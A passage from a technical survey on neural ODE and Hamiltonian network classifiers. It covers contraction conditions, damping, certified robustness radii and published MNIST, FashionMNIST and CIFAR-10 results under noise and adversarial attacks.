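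The energy from tanh activations has the same difficulty. For H = log cosh y₁ + log cosh y₂, with J a quarter-turn rotation and R = γI, the Jacobian is (J − γI)D. The condition for Euclidean contraction is again γ > |d₁ − d₂|/(2√(d₁d₂)), because the gradient of log cosh is tanh, which flattens.

### A particle in a double well

With more than one resting point, neighbouring trajectories may never come back together. A particle with position q and momentum p moves in a valley with two low points, subject to friction μ:

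H = ½p² + ¼(q² − 1)², q' = p, p' = q − q³ − μp.

The energy falls at the rate μp². The wells are at q = 1 and q = −1, and the top of the barrier between them is an equilibrium at (0, 0) with energy ¼.

If the particle is released at rest from q = 0.000001 or q = −0.000001, it starts with slightly less energy than the barrier. Damping only removes energy, so the particle can never cross q = 0. It settles at q = 1 from the first start and at q = −1 from the second. The energy balance therefore guarantees that an initial difference of two millionths grows to 2.

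The rate of separation follows from the linearised equation at the barrier, where perturbations grow at the rate

(−μ + √(μ² + 4))/2.

For μ = 0.1 this is about 0.95, so by T = 10 the flow stretches some perturbation of the barrier state by a factor of more than 13,000. Friction of μ = 10 lowers the rate to 0.1, but no amount of friction makes it zero. Changing the norm cannot make the system contracting either, because contraction brings any two trajectories together, and a particle resting in one well never approaches a particle resting in the other.

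This conflict is unavoidable in any network with several attracting equilibria. In *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026) designed such a network by multiplying several convex energies, each equal to zero at a different point. They proved that a network whose energy has two or more minima must also have at least one equilibrium that is not a minimum, much as a path between two valleys must cross a pass. If R has only positive eigenvalues and all the extra equilibria are unstable in a suitable sense, all starting states except a set of zero volume converge to one of the intended minima.

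A guarantee that holds for almost every initial state is strong for a physical model but gives little protection against an attacker. The exceptional states form the boundaries between regions that lead to different minima. A random initial state has no chance of landing exactly on a boundary, but an attacker only needs to push the state across one to change which minimum it reaches.

The design models physical systems better when they have several resting points. On the double well, Heilig and colleagues measured a test error of 0.0009, against 0.0883 for the single-minimum network of Roth and colleagues and 0.0039 for an unconstrained neural ODE. On a pendulum above four magnets, the unconstrained network was more accurate, with an error of 0.0152 against 0.0248 for their design. Heilig and colleagues started training with the equilibria placed near their true positions, which a user may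 not know. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) also drops the convexity requirement and uses known stable equilibria to guide the learning.

### Certificates from energy levels

The energy balance can still certify an outcome. In the double well, trajectories that start with q > 0 and energy below ¼ stay in that region, because leaving would require more energy. A classifier that reads only the sign of the final q therefore assigns the same class to every starting point in the region, at every depth. The largest disc around the resting point (1, 0) that fits inside the region has radius √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so this is a certified radius for that point. Around (0.1, 0), close to the barrier, the certified radius is only about 0.07.

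This certificate limits where a perturbed trajectory can go, but not how far it moves from the original one. It does not require contraction or a Lipschitz constant. It does not require friction either, because even an undamped particle cannot cross the barrier from these starting points.

Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, use damping to make such regions withstand a continuing outside input. Their energy function can have many wells but always rises far from the origin. They take a region around one minimum, bounded by a surface of constant energy. On that surface, the energy cannot rise if

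‖u‖ ≤ ∇HᵀR∇H / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖,

because the damping then removes energy at least as fast as the input can supply it. The smallest value of this ratio over the surface is a radius for the input. As long as u stays within it, no trajectory can leave the region.

In the double well, where u is a force on the particle, this radius depends on the damping. If friction acts only on the momentum, the ratio is μ|p|, which tends to zero near the points where the particle turns around, so the certified radius is zero. With damping of 0.1 on both coordinates, the radius is 0.05 at energy 0.125, 0.039 at 0.24 and 0.013 at 0.249, and it falls to zero at the barrier. Betteti and colleagues found the same weakening near the barrier in their trained model of a double well.

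They also modelled the flight of a small drone, training on half-second recordings and predicting five seconds ahead. Their model's error was 369, against 1,364 for an unconstrained network. In one flight, the unconstrained network's prediction left the certified region after about two seconds, while theirs stayed inside. On a type of flight not used in training, their model was less accurate over the first half second, but its predictions remained bounded afterwards. They caution that the guarantee covers the learned model, not the drone.

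That limitation matters less for a classifier, because the learned network is itself the system being certified. But the radius that Betteti and colleagues compute applies to the continuing input u, whereas an attacker on a neural ODE classifier changes the starting state. Certifying an image would require the distance from its starting state to the edge of the region, and an output layer that assigns the same class to the whole region. The weights would also have to stay fixed with depth. If they change between layers, so does the energy H, and a region that traps trajectories in one layer may not trap them in the next.

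## Damping strong enough to ensure contraction, and its cost

Contraction can give a guarantee even when the weights change from layer to layer, because it compares two trajectories that pass through the same layers. Zakwan and colleagues designed a Hamiltonian network that contracts for any weights if its damping is strong enough.

### The contractive Hamiltonian network

The network follows

y' = (J − γI)·∇H(y), with ∇H(y) = Kᵀσ(Ky + b) + (LᵀL + κI)y.

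The antisymmetric matrix J is constant, γ sets the damping, and κ is a small positive constant. K, b and L are learned and can differ at every depth.

The damping γI alone would not be enough, because it fades where units saturate. The term (LᵀL + κI)y prevents this by adding a quadratic bowl to the energy. The second derivatives of H form the matrix

S = KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI,

whose eigenvalues lie between c₁ and c₂ at every state. Here c₁ is κ plus the smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL, and c₂ is κ + ‖L‖² + s‖K‖², where s is the largest activation slope. If the weights vary, c₁ is the smallest such value over all depths and c₂ the largest. Since c₁ is positive, H curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount, which makes it strongly convex.

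### The theorem and its proof

Let α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁). This number is 0 if the curvature is the same in every direction and close to 1 if the energy surface has long, nearly flat valleys. Zakwan and colleagues prove that the network is contracting if

γ ≥ ‖J‖·√((α² + ε)/(1 − α² − ε))

for some ε > 0 with α² + ε < 1. A second theorem bounds the sensitivity matrix:

‖∂y(T)/∂y(T − t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt/2), where ρ = εβ(γ² + ‖J‖²)/γ and β = (c₁ + c₂)/2.

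The norm is Euclidean and the constant C is 1, so perturbations never grow, even briefly.

Contrary to the first theorem, ε cannot be the contraction rate in general. Shrinking H slows the flow and hence the contraction, but leaves α and ε unchanged. With K = L = 0, κ = 0.0004 and ‖J‖ = γ = 1, the theorem allows ε = 1/2, but the state decays at a rate of 0.0004. The second theorem's rate, ρ/2, is 0.0002 here, which is a valid lower bound.

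The proof can be shortened. A small perturbation δ obeys δ' = (J − γI)Sδ. Write S = βI + X, where X is the uneven part of the curvature and has norm at most μ = (c₂ − c₁)/2. Since δᵀJδ = 0, the even part contributes only damping:

½·d/dt ‖δ‖² = −βγ‖δ‖² + δᵀ(J − γI)Xδ.

Jδ is perpendicular to δ, so by Pythagoras the vector (J − γI)ᵀδ is at most √(γ² + ‖J‖²) times as long as δ. The last term is therefore at most μ√(γ² + ‖J‖²)·‖δ‖², and the perturbation shrinks at a rate of at least

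r = βγ − μ√(γ² + ‖J‖²).

Zakwan and colleagues bound the same term with a matrix inequality. For the largest ε that γ allows, their rate ρ/2 is between half of r and r. Both rates are positive under the same condition. Setting r > 0, squaring, and using β² − μ² = c₁c₂ gives

γ > ‖J‖·(c₂ − c₁) / (2√(c₁c₂)),

which is also the limit of their condition as ε tends to 0.

A two-dimensional example shows that this condition can be sharp. Let J be a quarter turn, K = I and L = 0, so that S is diagonal with entries s₁ = d₁ + κ and s₂ = d₂ + κ. As with damping inside the activation, every small perturbation shrinks if γ > |s₁ − s₂|/(2√(s₁s₂)). No γ would be enough without κ. The worst case is one saturated unit beside an unsaturated one, where the entries approach κ and 1 + κ for tanh. These limits are c₁ and c₂, so any γ below the theorem's threshold lets some perturbation grow.

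### How much damping this takes

In their image experiments, Zakwan and colleagues set L = 0 and κ = 0.0004. Suppose that ‖K‖ = ‖J‖ = 1 and the activation is tanh. Then c₁ = 0.0004 and c₂ = 1.0004, and γ must be at least

1/(2√(0.0004 · 1.0004)) ≈ 25.

At that level, damping is much stronger than rotation. If K is orthogonal, a state near the origin shrinks at a rate of 25 while it turns at one radian per unit of time, so it loses more than 90% of its length in a tenth of a radian. The network is close to y' = −25·Kᵀσ(Ky + b), which follows the steepest descent of the energy, and little of the Hamiltonian motion remains.

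Larger weights make this worse. Doubling ‖K‖ doubles the required γ to 50 and multiplies the decay rate near the origin by eight, to 200.

Most of the damping is needed because κ is so small. In the table, ‖K‖ = ‖J‖ = 1 and κ varies. The third column assumes an orthogonal K and the smallest allowed γ. The last column gives the longest forward Euler step for which a bound derived below rules out growth, at the best choice of γ.

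| κ | Smallest γ | Decay rate near the origin | Longest safe Euler step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25 | 25 | 0.031 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

With κ = 1, the network contracts with about a seventieth of the damping. But the linear part, κ(J − γI)y, which is the same for every input, is larger, so the learned weights determine less of the motion.

### Updating γ during training

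The threshold for γ depends on K and L, which change throughout training, so Zakwan and colleagues readjust γ after each weight update. They run the network and backpropagate the loss with γ fixed, update the weights, then recompute c₁ and c₂ and adjust γ and ε to satisfy the condition again.

They have no proof that this procedure converges, but it never failed in their experiments. Stopping it after any complete round leaves a contracting flow, so the guarantee does not depend on convergence. However, each adjustment of γ changes the function the network computes, and the preceding gradient step does not account for this change.

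### Whether forward Euler keeps the guarantee

The theorem covers the exact flow, while the experiments used forward Euler layers with h = 0.1. The derivative of one layer is I + h(J − γI)S. Splitting S as before bounds its norm by

√((1 − hβγ)² + h²β²‖J‖²) + hμ√(γ² + ‖J‖²),

and this is at most 1 exactly when

h ≤ 2r / (c₁c₂(γ² + ‖J‖²)).

At the smallest allowed γ, the rate r is zero, so no step size satisfies the condition. As damping increases, the largest safe step first grows and then shrinks, because strongly damped layers overshoot.

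For κ = 0.0004 and ‖K‖ = ‖J‖ = 1, the longest safe step is 0.031, reached when γ is about 43. In the planar network with K = I, this limit is exact, so no choice of γ makes layers with h = 0.1 non-expansive. With γ = 25 and no biases, each such layer stretches small perturbations of the origin by a factor of 1.5. Twelve layers stretch them by a factor of more than 130, whereas the exact flow would shrink them almost to zero.

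The standard J in the image experiments has norm 1, but Zakwan and colleagues do not report the trained ‖K‖ or γ. A step of 0.1 can be safe if ‖K‖ is below about 0.67 and γ is suitable. It is also safe for ‖K‖ = 1 with κ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Zakwan and colleagues leave methods that preserve contraction to future work. Without such a method, a certificate has to use the bound for the layers instead of the theorem for the flow.

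### From the flow to a certified radius

Zakwan and colleagues conclude from their second theorem that a small change at the input cannot cause a significant change at the output. This is true of the map from y(0) to y(T), but not necessarily of the whole classifier, because an attacker changes the image and the theorem does not restrict the convolutional input layer or the output layer.

If these two layers have Lipschitz constants L_in and L_out, the exact flow gives

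certified radius = margin / (√2·L_in·e^(−ρT/2)·L_out).

Here the margin is computed from the scores before softmax. Suppose L_in = 3, L_out = 5 and the margin is 2. If the flow barely contracts, the radius is 2/(√2·15), or about 0.09. If the flow halves every distance and the margin stays at 2, the radius doubles. But if the shrinking is uniform, the margin also halves, so the radius stays the same.

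For forward Euler, the product of the layer bounds replaces e^(−ρT/2). Every quantity in this calculation is available after training, so Zakwan and colleagues could have reported certified radii, but they tested the networks on noisy images instead.

### The 2022 experiments

They first compared an ordinary neural ODE with a contractive Hamiltonian one on six points in the plane, three in each of two classes. After training both networks to separate the classes, they measured how far every point could move in any direction without being misclassified. This radius was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the contractive one. In two dimensions this measures robustness directly, although only at six points. The comparison does not include an undamped Hamiltonian network.

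The second comparison, on MNIST, does. It covers residual, Hamiltonian and contractive Hamiltonian networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, all trained on clean images. The test images had either Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 or 0.2, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 5% or 20% of the pixels black or white. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt and pepper, 5% | Salt and pepper, 20% |
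|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.0 | 63.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| 4 | Hamiltonian | 94.6 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 23.8 |
| 4 | Contractive | 92.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.3 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 28.1 |
| 8 | Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| 8 | Contractive | 89.0 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 72.2 |
| 12 | Residual | 96.9 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
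| 12 | Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| 12 | Contractive | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 72.8 |

The contractive network did best under every kind of noise at every depth. The undamped Hamiltonian network did worse than the residual network at 4 and 12 layers and better at 8, so conserving energy did not consistently protect against noise.

The differences between the two non-contractive networks may be largely due to chance. Each score under noise is an average over ten noisy copies of the test set, but Zakwan and colleagues report no repeated training runs. When they later trained an ordinary neural ODE ten times on MNIST, its accuracy under Gaussian noise averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The contractive network's lead of 18 to 59 points over the others is more convincing because it appears in all twelve comparisons.

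None of these figures is a certified accuracy. Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 has a typical length of about 6.3 over 784 pixels, but it points in a random direction, so it is a much weaker test than an attack.

With 8 layers, the contractive network was 8 points less accurate on clean data than the residual network and 6 points less accurate than the undamped Hamiltonian one. With 8 or 12 layers, it scored below the 92.64% that Galimberti and colleagues had reached with no Hamiltonian layers, so the contractive network's hidden layers may have removed more useful information than they added.

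### The return of vanishing gradients

The bound e^(−ρt/2) applies to the same sensitivity matrix that carries gradients backward, so gradients cannot explode but can vanish. With ρ = 1 and a depth of 20, a gradient reaches the input with at most 0.005% of its original length.

This conflict led Haber and Ruthotto to avoid contraction. It is unavoidable over large depths because the undamped designs keep ‖Φ‖ at or above 1, whereas contraction forces it towards zero.

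Contraction also limits a deep network's ability to distinguish inputs. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that a contracting flow with fixed weights has exactly one equilibrium. The map that advances the state by one unit of time shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point. If the flow moved that point, it would trace a loop, and every point on the loop would also be a fixed point of the map, contradicting uniqueness. The fixed point is therefore an equilibrium of the flow, and every trajectory converges to it.

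In a network with a single global attractor, inputs from all classes end up close together given enough time. Luo and colleagues object that this shrinks the margins between classes. The damage comes from shrinking some features more than others, which can erase the ones that separate two classes.

### Finite depth and slow contraction

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, argues that contraction need not do much harm in a network of finite depth, because trajectories followed for a limited time need not converge to the same point. It adds that the designer chooses the contraction rate.

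Their own settings are mild, with a flow time of T = 0.1 and a target rate of ρ = 2. Their condition makes distances fall at least as fast as e^(−ρt/2), so it requires them to shrink by only about 10% over the whole flow, which is too little to make gradients vanish.

But perturbations can decay much faster than the guaranteed rate. The contractive Hamiltonian network with κ = 0.0004 and γ = 25 has a guaranteed rate near zero because the proof must cover directions in which units have saturated. For an orthogonal K without biases, the exact flow still multiplies small perturbations of the origin by e^(−30), or about 10⁻¹³, over a depth of 1.2. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.35, the factor is 0.43. The defence that contraction is slow therefore works only if the damping is moderate.

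Zakwan and colleagues also measured gradients in a 16-layer contractive network trained to separate two circles of points, with κ = 0.04, ε = 10⁻⁹ and a total depth of 0.01. The norms of the sensitivity matrices stayed between 0.32 and 1 throughout training, and the network classified 99.12% of test points correctly. The gradients did not vanish, but no theorem guarantees this. A norm of 0.32 over a depth of 0.01 corresponds to an average decay rate of more than 100 per unit depth, so extending the same dynamics to a depth of 0.1 could make the gradients negligible.

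### Mixing expanding and contracting layers

A network can also let some layers expand distances as long as others compensate. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, alternate between two kinds of flow:

y' = −Pᵀσ(Py + p) and y' = σ(Qy + q).

The matrices P and Q are orthogonal, and σ(x) = max(x, x/2), so its slope is always 1/2 or 1. The first flow shrinks all distances at a rate of at least 1/2. The second stretches them at a rate of at most 1. If the network runs the first flow for time t₁ and the second for time t₂, its Lipschitz constant is at most

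e^(t₂ − t₁/2),

so the whole network is non-expansive if t₂ ≤ t₁/2.

The forward Euler version needs its own condition. For steps h₁ and h₂, Celledoni and colleagues require

(1 + h₂)·√(1 − h₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

At h₁ = 1/2 this rule allows an expanding step of h₂ = 0.15, and at h₁ = 1 it allows none. The rule is stricter than necessary, because the contracting layer's derivative, I − h₁PᵀDP, is symmetric and so has norm at most 1 − h₁/2 for any h₁ up to 4/3. The condition (1 + h₂)(1 − h₁/2) ≤ 1 is therefore sufficient, and it allows h₂ = 1/3 at h₁ = 1/2 and h₂ = 1 at h₁ = 1. Celledoni and colleagues relax their own rule differently, by dividing each step in two.

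Celledoni and colleagues first tested the idea on points in the plane, with 100 training runs for each design and ten residual layers per network. Networks with only contracting layers had a median accuracy of 97.33% and a median total time of 19.82. Networks that mixed contracting and expanding layers reached 98% with a total time of 1.84. The expanding layers let the network separate the classes with much less motion.

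On CIFAR-10, the constrained networks kept more accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack than an ordinary residual network with about twice as many parameters, at all three margin settings used in training. Celledoni and colleagues do not report certified accuracy, although their architecture would support certificates. The training penalty only pushes the weights toward orthogonality, so a certificate would have to use the norms of the trained weights. It would also have to account for the layers that increase the number of channels, which are unconstrained.

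Gradients can still vanish when contracting and expanding layers are mixed. The contracting layers shrink every direction, while the expanding ones may stretch only a few, so some directions can shrink a lot overall. Celledoni and colleagues observed that the alternating blocks usually have a small Lipschitz constant. Their design limits growth without requiring every layer to contract, but it has no lower bound like the one for symplectic layers.

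In such a mixture, antisymmetric layers would require half as much time in the contracting flow as general layers with the same ‖A‖, because their worst growth rate is half as large. With ‖A‖ = 1, one unit of time in the contracting flow above cancels the worst possible growth from one unit in an antisymmetric layer, while a general layer requires two units.

### Penalties that encourage contraction

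The contractive Hamiltonian network enforces its condition after every update. The 2025 paper by the same group instead adds a penalty to the training loss, which works for neural ODEs without Hamiltonian structure. In its most general form, the penalty measures how far the symmetric part of the Jacobian is from satisfying the contraction condition at each state the training images pass through.

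Even a penalty of zero establishes the condition only at the sampled points and, by continuity, in some neighbourhood of unknown size around them. An attacker can push a trajectory outside that neighbourhood.

A second version penalises the weights directly. For y' = σ(Wy + b) with activation slopes between a and 1, the flow is contracting if every row i satisfies

−2a·w_ii > ρ + Σ(|w_ij| + |w_ji|),

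where the sum runs over all j ≠ i. The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition covers every state. If the trained weights satisfy it, the bound is proved, but adding the penalty to the loss does not ensure that they will.

The condition can require heavy damping. For a 64 × 64 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all ±0.1, with a = 0.1 as in the experiments, the sum is 12.6 in every row, so each diagonal entry must be below −63 even for a rate close to zero. Gershgorin's theorem does not account for cancellations between positive and negative entries. Damping outside the activation needed a γ of only about 0.8 for an antisymmetric matrix of this size.

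The experiments applied the weight penalty to convolutional networks, using the filter entries to avoid building the full matrix W. The table gives mean accuracy over ten training runs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and PGD can change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Data | Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
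|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 98% | 45% | 63% |
| MNIST | With penalty | 98% | 79% | 86% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 88% | 47% | 29% |
| FashionMNIST | With penalty | 88% | 72% | 47% |

Unlike the contractive Hamiltonian network, these networks lost no clean accuracy. On MNIST, mean accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked images stayed about the same as the target rate ρ varied from 0.1 to 15. If every network had met its target, the flow would have shrunk distances by at least 0.5% at ρ = 0.1 and at least 53% at ρ = 15. This suggests that the benefit came from preventing distances from growing, and that faster contraction added little. The evidence is indirect, because the paper does not report how closely the trained networks met their targets.

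### Small changes to the weights

De Marinis and colleagues seek an upper bound on the flow map's Lipschitz constant without requiring contraction. Their flow is y' = σ(Ay + b), with activation slopes between m and 1. Let δ be the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all diagonal matrices D with entries in this range. The logarithmic norm bound then gives a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(δT), whatever the sign of δ.

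The method first trains the network normally. If δ is too large, it looks for the smallest change to A, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, that brings δ down to a chosen target. An inner procedure finds the best change of a given size, and an outer one adjusts the size until δ reaches the target. The method then fixes the new A and retrains the other weights. For a 64 × 64 matrix the search takes seconds, but training twice doubles the total computation.

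The bound covers the whole classifier. For MNIST, a linear input layer A₁ reduces each image to 64 numbers, the flow runs for T = 1, and the output layer has norm 1, so

L ≤ ‖A₁‖·e^δ.

De Marinis and colleagues argue that forcing δ below zero reduces accuracy too much and that a moderate positive value is often better. They compared their method with an ordinary neural ODE and with y' = −Aᵀσ(Ay + b), which is non-expansive by design. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under a single-step gradient attack, whose size is the largest change to any pixel value. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

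| Data, attack size | Ordinary | Adjusted weights | Non-expansive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.10 | 97.7%, 14.3% | 97.7%, 61.9% | 90.2%, 55.6% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.05 | 88.2%, 18.0% | 88.4%, 50.5% | 83.3%, 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 74.6%, 37.5% | 76.2%, 51.5% | 75.2%, 46.0% |
| SVHN, 0.010 | 91.7%, 36.0% | 92.2%, 59.7% | 90.7%, 55.3% |

The non-expansive network's clean accuracy on MNIST is close to that of the 8- and 12-layer contractive Hamiltonian networks. This is plausible because strong damping turns a Hamiltonian network into almost the same downhill flow as the non-expansive network.

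The middle column makes the trade-off look better than it is. De Marinis and colleagues chose the target for δ separately for each attack size, so the clean score and the attacked score can come from different networks, and a single network might not achieve both.

They also tested a version that changes only the diagonal of A, which amounts to damping inside the activation with a separate strength for each unit. Under the same attacks, it reached 57.5% on MNIST and 57.6% on FashionMNIST, where it did seven points better than changing the whole matrix. Inner damping can work here because the activation's slope never falls below m = 0.1, so no unit loses its damping completely.

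The formula for L is a proved bound, but δ is harder to compute reliably. The logarithmic norm is a convex function of D, so its maximum occurs where every slope is either m or 1. With 64 units, there are 2⁶⁴ such combinations of slopes. If a numerical search misses the worst combination, it underestimates δ and makes the certified radius too large.

A cruder bound avoids the search. Subtracting (1 + m)/2 from every slope leaves a diagonal matrix of norm at most (1 − m)/2, so

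δ ≤ (1 + m)/2 · λ + (1 − m)/2 · ‖A‖,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A. If A is antisymmetric, λ is zero. With m = 0.1 and ‖A‖ = 1.6, δ is at most 0.72, and the flow stretches distances by at most a factor of 2.1 over T = 1 without any damping. If the input and output layers have norm 1, a margin of 1 then gives a certified radius of 0.34.
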